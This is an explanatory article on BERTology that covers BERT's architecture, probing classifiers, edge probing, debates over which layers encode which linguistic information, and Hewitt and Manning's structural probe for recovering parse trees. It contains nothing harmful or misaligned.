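# BERTology: what probing revealed about linguistic structure in BERT

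## What BERT is and how researchers look inside it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that four researchers at Google released in October 2018. It learned from English books and Wikipedia articles by predicting hidden words, without being given grammar rules or sentences with their structure marked. It still beat earlier systems on a wide range of language tasks, and other researchers began studying what it had learned about English. This research is called BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed over 150 studies of BERT.

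Until the mid-2010s, engineers who thought a task required grammar supplied it by hand. *Schrödinger's tree*, a paper on syntax and neural language models, describes how they wrote templates that extracted parts of speech, word forms and tree structure, and fed the results to simple, often linear, models. The templates fell out of use after the arrival of word embeddings, which are vectors that a computer learns for each word from the words that appear near it. BERT belongs to this later period, and its success was hard to interpret because it could mean either that the tasks had never needed much grammar or that the network had learned some substitute for it from raw text.

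### From text to hidden states

Before BERT processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into wordpieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus a piece for "less". The tokeniser also adds special tokens. A classification token, CLS, goes at the start of every input, and a separator, SEP, goes after each stretch of text, of which an input can have one or two. A single sentence of eleven words and a full stop therefore becomes fourteen tokens, if every word is in the vocabulary.

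Each token then becomes a vector, the sum of three learned vectors that represent the wordpiece, its position, and the stretch of text it belongs to. At this stage, the word "store" contributes the same numbers in every sentence. Context enters in the layers above, a stack of blocks that all use the Transformer design from 2017. Each layer takes in one vector per token and produces a new one, called a hidden state. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters.

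Tokens exchange information through attention heads, of which BERT-base has 12 in each layer and BERT-large 16. From the hidden state of each token $i$ a head computes three short vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of 64 numbers. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

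The weights for one token are positive and sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of the values of every token in the input, including itself. The B in BERT stands for "bidirectional" because each token can draw on tokens to both its left and its right. In GPT, the OpenAI model whose size BERT-base matches, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left.

The layer combines the outputs of its heads, then passes each token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network that widens it to four times its length and narrows it again. In both steps, a skip connection adds the step's input to its output, so the step only has to adjust the hidden state rather than rebuild it. Layer normalisation then subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

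The 12 layers of BERT-base produce about 129,000 unlabeled numbers for a fourteen-token sentence, and BERTologists try to interpret them.

### Learning by filling gaps

Most of what BERT learned came from masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random and trained the network to predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. A full sequence of 512 tokens therefore yields about 77 predictions, about 61 of them at mask tokens. An output layer uses the final hidden state at each picked position to assign a probability to every wordpiece in the vocabulary. Training adjusts all the parameters to lower $-\log p(\text{original token})$.

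The random and untouched tokens matter for studying hidden states. The finished network is used on ordinary text, which never contains the mask token. During training, nothing marks which visible words are genuine and which the network will have to predict, so Devlin and colleagues argue that it must keep a contextual representation of every token. That gives researchers some reason to expect useful information in the hidden state of an unmasked word.

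In a second exercise, run alongside the first, BERT received two stretches of text and had to decide, from the hidden state of CLS, whether the second followed the first in the original source. It reached 97 to 98% accuracy. It is doubtful that this exercise helped. Devlin and colleagues found that without it BERT-base fell from 88.4 to 84.9 on a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them, but Rogers and colleagues cite three later papers in which dropping it did no harm or helped slightly. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from Wikipedia, and went over them about 40 times.

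People then use the trained network in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of the task, which changes every parameter. Alternatively, they freeze the network and feed its hidden states to a separate model. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached an F1 score of 96.4 on the development data (F1 balances missed names against false alarms). A small recurrent network that took the top four frozen layers as input scored 96.1, so nearly everything the task required was available without changing BERT's parameters. But the same recurrent network scored 91.0 when it received only BERT's input embeddings, before any layer had added context, so much of the 96.1 may come from the recurrent network.

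Studies of what BERT learned from raw text mostly use the frozen network, since fine-tuning mixes in whatever the labelled examples teach.

### Why this model

BERT's results gave linguists reason to ask how it worked. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT-large scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT. On the GLUE task of judging whether English sentences are acceptable, it scored 60.5, compared with 45.4 for GPT and 35.0 for the best system before GPT. That score does not settle what BERT had learned from raw text, because it came after fine-tuning on 8,500 labelled sentences. Google also published the code and trained parameters, so anyone with a modest computer could examine the model's internals.

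Nobody could explain why BERT worked so well. Rogers and colleagues point out that the Transformer's design owes little to any theory of how people process language, and that the size of these models limits how often researchers can change one part and retrain to see what that part does. Researchers therefore examined models that had already been trained. The survey by Rogers and colleagues, written a little over a year into this work, covers what BERT encodes about syntax, meaning and the world, where in the network it might encode this, and how far the model can be shrunk without loss. They concluded that the field still had more questions than answers.

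Research on grammar inside language models still relies heavily on BERT, a 2018 network, and on English. In *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 papers, published between 2018 and October 2024, that look for linguistic knowledge in Transformers that had not been fine-tuned. Of these, 122 examine BERT or its counterparts for other single languages, 145 examine English and 113 deal with syntax. The reviewers found none on Llama, Meta's much larger family of models. They attribute this to the methods, which need a model's internal numbers and so become expensive as models grow and impossible to use when companies keep the parameters private.

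The research also had theoretical interest. Baroni and Linzen (2020) survey work on the syntactic abilities of neural networks and connect it to an old dispute over how much a language learner must start with. Evidence that a network can learn real grammatical knowledge from raw text would bear on that dispute. *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020) brought the topic to a general scientific readership. Sceptics, whom López-Otal and colleagues also cite, reply that such models may only track which tokens tend to occur together, and that this does not count as grammar.

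### The grammar of one sentence

To put that dispute to a test one needs some terms from linguistics, and a single sentence can illustrate nearly all of them:

> The chef who ran to the store was out of food.

John Hewitt, then at Stanford, used the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" in his 2019 blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. The chef is out of food, but the sentence could be misread because "store" stands right next to "was" and the last six words would make a complete sentence by themselves.

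A word's part of speech is its grammatical class. For example, "chef" and "store" are nouns, and "ran" and "was" are verbs. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "the chef who ran to the store" is a constituent because "she" could replace it. The words "the store was out of food" are next to each other in that sentence but don't form a constituent.

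A dependency tree links every word in a sentence except one to the word that governs it. In Hewitt's tree, "was" is at the top and "chef" is attached to it as its subject. "Ran" is attached to "chef", "to" to "ran", and "store" to "to", so "store" is four steps from "was" even though the two words are next to each other in the sentence. Other annotation schemes would attach "store" directly to "ran", and Rogers and colleagues warn that the choice of scheme can affect what a study finds. Researchers take their trees from treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose structure people have annotated or corrected by hand. The Penn Treebank is the usual one for English.

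Semantic roles describe who does what in an event. In "the chef who ran to the store", the chef is the runner and the store is the destination, and these roles stay the same in "the store that the chef ran to". Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the chef" and "she" if the story continues with "she bought flour".

The last phenomenon is subject-verb agreement, which researchers in the field test often. An English verb agrees in number with its subject even when other nouns stand between them, as in "The chef who ran to the stores *was* out of food". If the verb is hidden, a network that copies the number of the nearest noun, "stores", will wrongly guess "were". Training a network to fill gaps therefore pushes it at least somewhat toward tracking subjects. It is hard to say how much, because in many sentences the nearest noun is the subject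 anyway.

### Observing behaviour and building a readout

Hewitt's post distinguishes two ways to find out whether a network has responded to that pressure. One is an observational study, which gives the network the task it was trained on, using sentences the researcher has carefully chosen. For example, the researcher hides "was" in a sentence and checks whether BERT gives "was" a higher probability than "were". Such a study needs no theory of how the network arrives at its answer, so it doesn't explain what happens inside the network.

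A constructive study starts from a guess about how the hidden states might encode a property. The researcher chooses a family of functions, such as all linear ones, and uses labelled data to find the one that best recovers the property from the hidden states. If it succeeds, the researcher has evidence for the guess and a tool for extracting the property. Hewitt acknowledges that a researcher who wants to know whether the network has learned parts of speech, for example, instead finds out whether the network encodes them in a form that this family of functions can extract.

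The function that comes out of a constructive study is a probe: a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the hidden states of a frozen network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the definition in symbols. Let $f$ be the original network and $f_\ell(x)$ the hidden states that its layer $\ell$ produces for a text $x$. A probe is a second function

$$g: f_\ell(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

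where $\hat{z}$ is a guess at the property $z$. Only $g$ learns. To probe layer 6 of BERT-base for parts of speech, one runs a treebank through the network, stores the layer-6 hidden state $h$ of every word along with its correct tag, and fits, in the simplest case, a linear classifier $g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. With a set of 17 tags, $W$ contains 13,056 numbers, a tiny model beside BERT's 110 million. One then scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. In information-theoretic terms this estimates the mutual information between $h$ and $z$, that is, how much knowing the hidden state reduces one's uncertainty about the tag. Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the choice of probe and of labelled data as well as on the network.

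The method is older than BERT. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied it to a translation system built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running state. They wanted to find out how much syntax the system had learned without being explicitly trained on it. According to the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), they found detailed information about individual words in the lower layers and more global information in the higher ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) includes two other early examples: Giulianelli and colleagues decoded whether the subject was singular or plural from an LSTM as it processed sentences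 with subject-verb agreement, and Conneau and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors encode the depth of the parse tree.

The term "diagnostic classifier" is associated with *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). They worked out which values a network would have to track at each step if it followed a given strategy, then trained a classifier to predict those values from the hidden states. For example, if the network counts words, the classifier should be able to predict the count, whether it is encoded in one unit or spread across many. Inspecting units one at a time could easily miss a count that is spread across many.

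By 2018, the natural model to probe was ELMo, BERT's immediate predecessor, which joins the hidden states of two LSTM language models, one running left to right and the other right to left. BERT was released that autumn, and researchers could probe it with the same tools, with little change. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole syntax trees in the geometry of both models' hidden states.

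Early papers drew confident conclusions from their probes' scores. Hupkes and colleagues took high accuracy to show that the network computes the information in question, and low accuracy to suggest that the hidden states lack it. Both inferences are open to doubt. A probe can fail because it is the wrong kind of function to extract the information, and it can succeed on information that the network contains but does not use. Belinkov adds that authors described good scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without saying precisely what they meant.

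Suppose a probe recovers "chef" as the subject of "was" from a frozen layer of BERT, an attention head links the two words, and BERT predicts "was" when the verb is hidden. A network that simply matched the verb's number to the nearest noun would also predict "was", because "store" is singular. What can one conclude from each kind of evidence?

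## Which layers hold which linguistic information

A probe's score at one layer of BERT shows whether a property is decodable there. Researchers repeated the measurement at every layer, hoping to learn where each kind of linguistic information becomes available. They had in mind the order used in earlier language software, which engineers built as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and further programs used the output of earlier ones to mark names, assign semantic roles and match pronouns with the people or things they referred to.

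*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the order of the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline. Researchers still repeat this claim, but it depends on how one assigns a task to a layer, and there are several reasonable ways to do that.

### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues used a method called edge probing, which puts very different kinds of annotation into one format. For the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", it works like this:

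1. Run the sentence through frozen BERT and store the hidden states of all its tokens at every layer.
2. Choose one or two spans, a span being a word or a run of neighbouring words. For a question about the subject of the sentence, these would be "chef" and "was".
3. Give a small classifier the hidden states of the tokens inside the spans. It merges those of each span into one vector, using a learned weighted average, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network.
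4. Train the classifier to output the label in the treebank, here "subject".

The classifier never receives the hidden states of "who ran to the store", so any information it uses about those words must have reached "chef" or "was" through BERT's attention heads. The score at layer 0, the input embedding, shows how well the classifier does using only the identity of the words in the spans. Any improvement at later layers comes from context.

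Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks and scored them all by F1, so that they could compare them. The examples here are invented.

| Task | Spans | What the classifier predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | one | grammatical class of a word | "store" is a noun |
| Constituents | one | type of a phrase | "the chef who ran to the store" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | two | grammatical relation between two words | "chef" is the subject of "was" |
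| Entities | one | type of a named thing | "Toronto" is a place |
| Semantic roles | two | part that a phrase plays in an event | "the chef" is the one who "ran" |
| Semantic proto-roles | two | finer properties of that part | the chef ran on purpose |
| Relations | two | how two nouns are connected in meaning | "flour" is the content, "jar" the container |
| Coreference | two | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "the chef" and "she" do |

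### Two measures of where a task sits

Counting the input embedding, BERT-base produces 13 vectors for every token. Tenney and colleagues let the classifier mix them. For each task it learned a set of weights $s^{(\ell)}$, all positive and summing to one, and an overall scale $\gamma$, and it worked from the vectors

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. Their first measure, the centre of gravity, is the average layer number under these weights:

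$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a classifier puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 4, 6 and 8 and zero on the others. The centre of gravity is then $0.2 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 8 = 6.2$. Equal weights on all 13 vectors would give almost the same number, 6.0, even though they favour no layer. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is $\sum_\ell s^{(\ell)} \log(13\, s^{(\ell)})$ for BERT-base. It is 0 for equal weights and about 1.54 for this example.

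The second measure, the expected layer, comes from scores. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, of which the first could use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement when the classifier gets access to it:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

Here $P^{(\ell)}$ is the classifier that can use layers 0 to $\ell$. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain:

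$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If the scores at layers 0 to 3 are 70, 80, 86 and 88, the gains are 10, 6 and 2, and the expected layer is $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 6 + 3 \times 2)/18 = 1.56$. This calculation excludes the 70 points available without context and the 12 points that the probe never gains. The expected layer is roughly the depth at which the probe first classifies an example correctly, counting only examples that need some context and that it eventually classifies correctly.

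This reading fails when a layer lowers the score, because its gain is then negative. Rogers and colleagues note that this happened in five of the eight tasks, usually in the last layers. If layer 3 in the example had lowered the score from 86 to 84, the expected layer would have dropped to 1.14, even though layers 1 and 2 contributed as much as before.

The expected layer and the centre of gravity can differ a lot even when every gain is positive. With the original invented scores, a classifier with access to all the layers might well put its whole weight on layer 3, if that layer retains everything available lower down. Its centre of gravity would then be 3, about twice the expected layer. The expected layer is lower because the first few layers are enough to solve the many easy examples. The mixing weights come from a single classifier that has to handle the hard examples too, so they tend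 to favour layers where those can also be solved.

In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, but the highest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. They attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many labels. A claim that BERT handles parts of speech at a particular layer therefore means little unless it includes the measure used. Only the order of the tasks has much chance of staying the same under a different measure.

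### The order of the tasks

The order broadly held in BERT-large, where parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entity types fitted less neatly. The probe could label many names correctly from layer 1, but it improved only gradually on many others over the layers above. BERT-base showed the same general order in only 12 layers.

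Tenney and colleagues also found that syntax was easier to localise than meaning. For the syntactic tasks, the weights were concentrated on a few layers. For relations and semantic proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform, and the scores kept improving over nearly the whole network. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has no compact way of representing these properties or whether such properties are hard to localise in any network.

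At layer 0, before BERT has used any context, the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right, because most English words nearly always have the same tag ("the" is a determiner, whatever surrounds it). The early position of parts of speech in the order therefore depends on the remaining words, such as "store", which can be a noun or a verb. It shows that a little context is enough to tag most of these correctly.

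The order is also an average over thousands of examples, and single sentences depart from it. In one sentence, a baseball player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". In the lower layers, the entity probe labelled "Toronto" as a place. Further up, the semantic-role probe labelled it as the thing "smoked", meaning beaten. The entity label then changed to organisation, which is correct because "Toronto" here refers to the team. In another sentence, the probes at the lower layers labelled "today" in "China Today" as an ordinary word for a date. Higher up, they labelled it as a proper name and an organisation, and the semantic-role label changed last.

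A conventional pipeline couldn't change an entity's type after assigning its role, because the entity program would have finished before the role program started. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the network can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information. The examples are suggestive, but they came from a search for ambiguous sentences, so they don't show how common such revisions are. They also don't show that the role caused the change of entity type, because separate probes produced the two labels and something else in the sentence, perhaps "playoffs", could have changed both.

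Edge probing also leaves open whether BERT works like a software pipeline, in which the parser uses the part-of-speech tags. Tags become decodable in earlier layers than parses do, but this would happen whether BERT computed parses from tags or computed the two independently, with parses taking more layers.

### Other maps of the same layers

Liu and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on individual layers of BERT for seventeen tasks. Jawahar and colleagues (2019) tested the layers with tasks that Conneau and colleagues had designed for sentence vectors, and summarised their results as surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

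Rogers and colleagues report that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers across many tasks and methods. Hewitt and Manning's recovery of whole trees also works best there. Rogers and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues, which found that information about word order declines around layer 4 of BERT-base while information about hierarchical structure increases. This is compatible with Tenney and colleagues' finding that syntax comes "early", since they meant earlier than semantics, and layers 9 to 20 of a 24-layer network are mostly its middle.

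The studies conflict over the simplest tasks, part-of-speech tagging and chunking. Chunking means dividing a sentence into short phrases, such as "the chef" and "to the store", without building a tree. Tenney and colleagues placed tagging at the bottom of the order, and Jawahar and colleagues found the lower layers more useful for chunking. Liu and colleagues found that both tasks worked best in the middle layers of both BERT-base and BERT-large. Rogers and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, but they point out that the three studies used different tasks.

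For tagging, at least part of the conflict may come from different definitions of where the information is. Suppose a tagging probe scores 89 at layer 0, then 94, 95.5, 96, 96.3, 96.5 and 96.6 at layers 1 to 6, and gets slightly worse above that. The best layer is 6, but the expected layer, computed from the scores up to layer 6, is 1.6 because most of the improvement comes at layer 1. If this is what happened, Liu and colleagues measured where tags are easiest to read, and Tenney and colleagues measured where most of the context needed for them comes in. This wouldn't explain the disagreement over chunking, since Jawahar and colleagues also compared individual layers.

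Rogers and colleagues are more sceptical of the claim that semantics is in the top layers. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, only one semantic task scored best at the last layer, and three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. Some of these tasks are also only loosely semantic, such as identifying the tense of the main verb or the number of its subject. English marks both in the form of words, so a peak in the middle layers, near syntax, is roughly what one would expect.

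Everyday knowledge, a different kind of meaning, does seem to be encoded better in the higher layers. Rogers and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues, which found that relations from ConceptNet, a database of such knowledge, were encoded worst in the early layers. "Semantics" may be too broad a category to belong to particular layers. Rogers and colleagues remark that meaning permeates all of language, so it is not very surprising to find it spread over every layer, but this leaves open what the extra layers of BERT-large contribute.

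The last layers lead directly to the prediction of the masked word, which may account for some of the pattern. Rogers and colleagues use this to explain why the middle layers transfer best to other tasks. On this view, a probe could get worse near the top because those layers are preparing BERT's output, regardless of the linguistic level of the property being probed.

### Distance as an alternative explanation

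Coreference could come late in the layer order because it is a high-level task, or because a pronoun is often far from the noun it refers to. Jawahar and colleagues had already found that subject-verb agreement needs deeper layers when the subject is far from its verb, so the layers needed for a single task can change with distance.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this explanation on BERT-base. They used seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. For every example they measured the context length, the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last. They trained the probes on all the data, then grouped the test examples by context length and calculated the expected layer for each group. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included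 longer examples.

Differences in context length can reverse the apparent order of dependencies and named entities. Within every range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when Slobodkin and colleagues took only dependencies with a context length of nine or more and only entities with a length of three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer. In a hypothetical case, the expected layer might be 2 for short dependencies and 5 for long ones, and 3 for short entities and 6 for long ones. If 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entities are short, then dependencies average $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.7$ and entities average $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 6 = 3.3$ (assuming that context improves the scores of all the groups equally). Dependencies then seem to come later, although they come earlier at each length. Statisticians call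 this reversal Simpson's paradox.

One remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues use a quantity from causal analysis called the natural direct effect. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ and context length $c$, it is

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

The formula takes the difference between the tasks at each length, weights it by the length distribution of $t_1$, and averages the results. In the invented case, with entities as $t_1$ and dependencies as $t_2$, the difference is −1 at both lengths, so the effect is −1, whereas the raw averages differ by +1.4. For the real tasks, the correction made one difference more than 50 times larger (a change of 1.24 layers), shrank another by 86% (0.73 layers), and reversed the order of some pairs of tasks.

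When Slobodkin and colleagues allowed each task its own mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks, or about 4%. Many of those 196 require contrived data. The experiment didn't test the claim that parts of speech come first, because it didn't include that task. They reproduced the original measurements but disputed the interpretation that an example's position in the network depends on whether the task is lexical, syntactic or semantic. That position depends a fair amount on how far apart the relevant words are. This explanation is less striking than a rediscovered pipeline, but it is plausible because BERT's layers mix information between tokens.

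In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the probes of Tenney and colleagues and of Jawahar and colleagues, and found no conclusive support for a separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers. They criticised earlier work for looking only at differences between layers, but didn't conclude that BERT's internal organisation is unrelated to language. They built a probe called GridLoc, which also takes account of a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. With it they found regularities that they considered stronger than those across layers, so they thought depth may be the wrong variable for explaining how BERT works.

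### Whether newer models have the same layout

These studies all examined BERT, which was released in 2018. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer approach on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. On eight English tasks, they again found syntax in the early layers, semantics and information about entities in the middle layers, and discourse (relations beyond a single sentence) in later ones. The order isn't peculiar to BERT, since the models differ in size, in training data, and in whether they predict masked words or the next word.

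BERTologists usually place syntax in the middle layers and semantics at the top, but both seem to sit lower in Li and Subramani's account. They cite other work with similar findings. A study by He and colleagues found syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models such as Llama move from surface features to abstract ones earlier than older models did. Differences between the tasks and probes could still explain part of the shift. The retest also doesn't settle the dispute over BERT, because a confound such as context length could produce the same order in every model.

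Li and Subramani also examined lemma and inflection more closely in six languages. "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, or dictionary form, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network at every layer, using sentences from treebanks.

The linear probe recovered the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and did steadily worse after that. In DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3, and for Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy declined less for the neural network probe, which suggests that the upper layers still hold much of the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The lemma is probably easiest to recover in the first layers because the input embedding represents the wordpiece itself. Upper layers may still use a word's identity, however. Rogers and colleagues mention a 2019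 study by Voita and colleagues in which networks that learn to guess masked words lose information about a token's identity in the early layers and rebuild it in later ones.

Inflection was not concentrated in any particular layer. The linear probe scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer of every model (for Turkish, between 0.85 and 0.92), and the small neural network scored about the same. English words often show their inflection in their endings, so much of this information is available before the model uses any context, and later layers apparently keep it.

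These flat curves also depend on the probe. Li and Subramani tried a third kind, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On the same inflection task, the forests' accuracy was only 0.65 to 0.90, and it fell in deeper layers. Someone using only random forests might have concluded that inflection is encoded mainly in the lower layers.

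## Recovering parse trees from distances between word vectors

Edge probing can't show whether BERT represents a whole parse tree, because the classifier receives two words that the treebank links and only labels the relation between them. Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe must instead predict all the links in a sentence at once, using only a linear map.

### How the structural probe works

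In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four. These distances determine everything in the tree except the labels and directions of its edges, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1. If the distances between word vectors matched the distances in the tree, one could recover the tree from the vectors.

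Hidden states have to encode much more than syntax, so Hewitt and Manning didn't expect the raw distances to match. They looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps only the relevant part of each hidden state. Their hypothesis is that a single $B$, the same for every sentence, gives

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_T(w_i, w_j)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of word $w_i$ and $d_T$ is the distance in the tree. (If the tokeniser has split a word, they average the hidden states of its pieces.) For BERT-base, $B$ has 768 columns and up to 768 rows. It turns every hidden state into a new vector with one number per row.

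Hewitt and Manning fitted $B$ on the Penn Treebank, leaving BERT frozen. The training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \Big|$$

where $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$. If the probe puts "store" and "was" at 3.4 instead of 4, that pair contributes an error of 0.6. The division by $|s_\ell|^2$ stops long sentences, which have far more pairs of words, from dominating.

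For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts a distance for every pair of words, which gives 55 distances for the 11-word chef sentence. Hewitt and Manning turn these distances into a parse by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One can build it by starting at any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link from the tree to a word outside it. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the treebank's edges that appear among the predicted links. The chef sentence's tree has ten links, so eight correct ones would score 80.

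The edges of this tree have no direction, because the distance between "chef" and "was" is the same both ways. To find the directions, Hewitt and Manning trained another probe, with its own matrix $B$, to make the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$ match the depth of a word, which is the number of edges between it and the top of the tree. "Was" has depth 0, "chef" 1 and "store" 4. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other, and the word with the smallest predicted depth should be the top of the tree.

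Hewitt and Manning admit that a deep neural network trained on the same hidden states would almost certainly parse better. They wanted to test the strict claim about BERT's geometry that one linear map reveals all the distances in every tree. Using distances also makes the result depend less on the annotation scheme. If BERT attached "store" directly to "ran", as some schemes do, a few distances would change by one and the rest would stay the same.

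### Why the distance has to be squared

Squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones, and Hewitt and Manning left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a geometric explanation. Give every edge of the tree its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Put the top of the tree at zero, and reach every other word by adding a step of length 1 for each edge on the way. For the path from "was" to "store", this gives

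$$\begin{aligned}
\text{was} &= 0\\
\text{chef} &= e_1\\
\text{ran} &= e_1 + e_2\\
\text{to} &= e_1 + e_2 + e_3\\
\text{store} &= e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4
\end{aligned}$$

"Store" and "was" differ by four perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. The squared distance is 1 from "chef" to "was" and 3 from "store" to "chef". The same construction works for any tree, since a path of $m$ edges becomes $m$ perpendicular steps. The squared length of each vector equals the word's depth, so this layout would also satisfy the depth probe.

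Plain distances cannot match tree distances when a word has three or more neighbours, as "ran" does with "chef", "who" and "to". "Chef" and "to" must each be at distance 1 from "ran" and at distance 2 from each other, which is only possible if the three words lie on a straight line with "ran" in the middle. The same reasoning applies to "chef", "ran" and "who", so "who" must be in the same place as "to". But "who" and "to" are two edges apart in the tree. The perpendicular layout avoids this problem because the squared distance between "who" and "to" is $1 + 1 = 2$.

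Coenen and colleagues prove that for every power of the distance below 2, there is some tree that doesn't fit. Powers above 2 always allow a layout, but they know of no simple way to describe it. They also point out that the directions can be random, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Adding a random step to the vector of a word's governor would therefore be enough to place the word. This makes it more believable that BERT could arrive at such a layout, but it isn't evidence that BERT builds its hidden states this way.

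Even after the probe's transformation, squared distances between BERT's word vectors only roughly match distances in the parse tree. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the average squared distance between linked words for each grammatical relation. An exact match would give 1 for every relation, but the averages ranged from about 1.2, for example between a verb and its particle ("ran *out*"), to about 2.5, for example between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Coenen and colleagues think these systematic differences may reflect something quantitative in BERT's syntax that dependency grammar lacks. A simpler possibility is that the probe, a single linear map, fits some relations better than others.

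### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning ran the probe on BERT, on its predecessor ELMo and on several baselines. In the table, the distance correlation compares the rank order of predicted and true distances. The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the top word.

| Source of the vectors or tree | UUAS | Distance correlation | Top word found (%) |
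|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Random LSTM network over those embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
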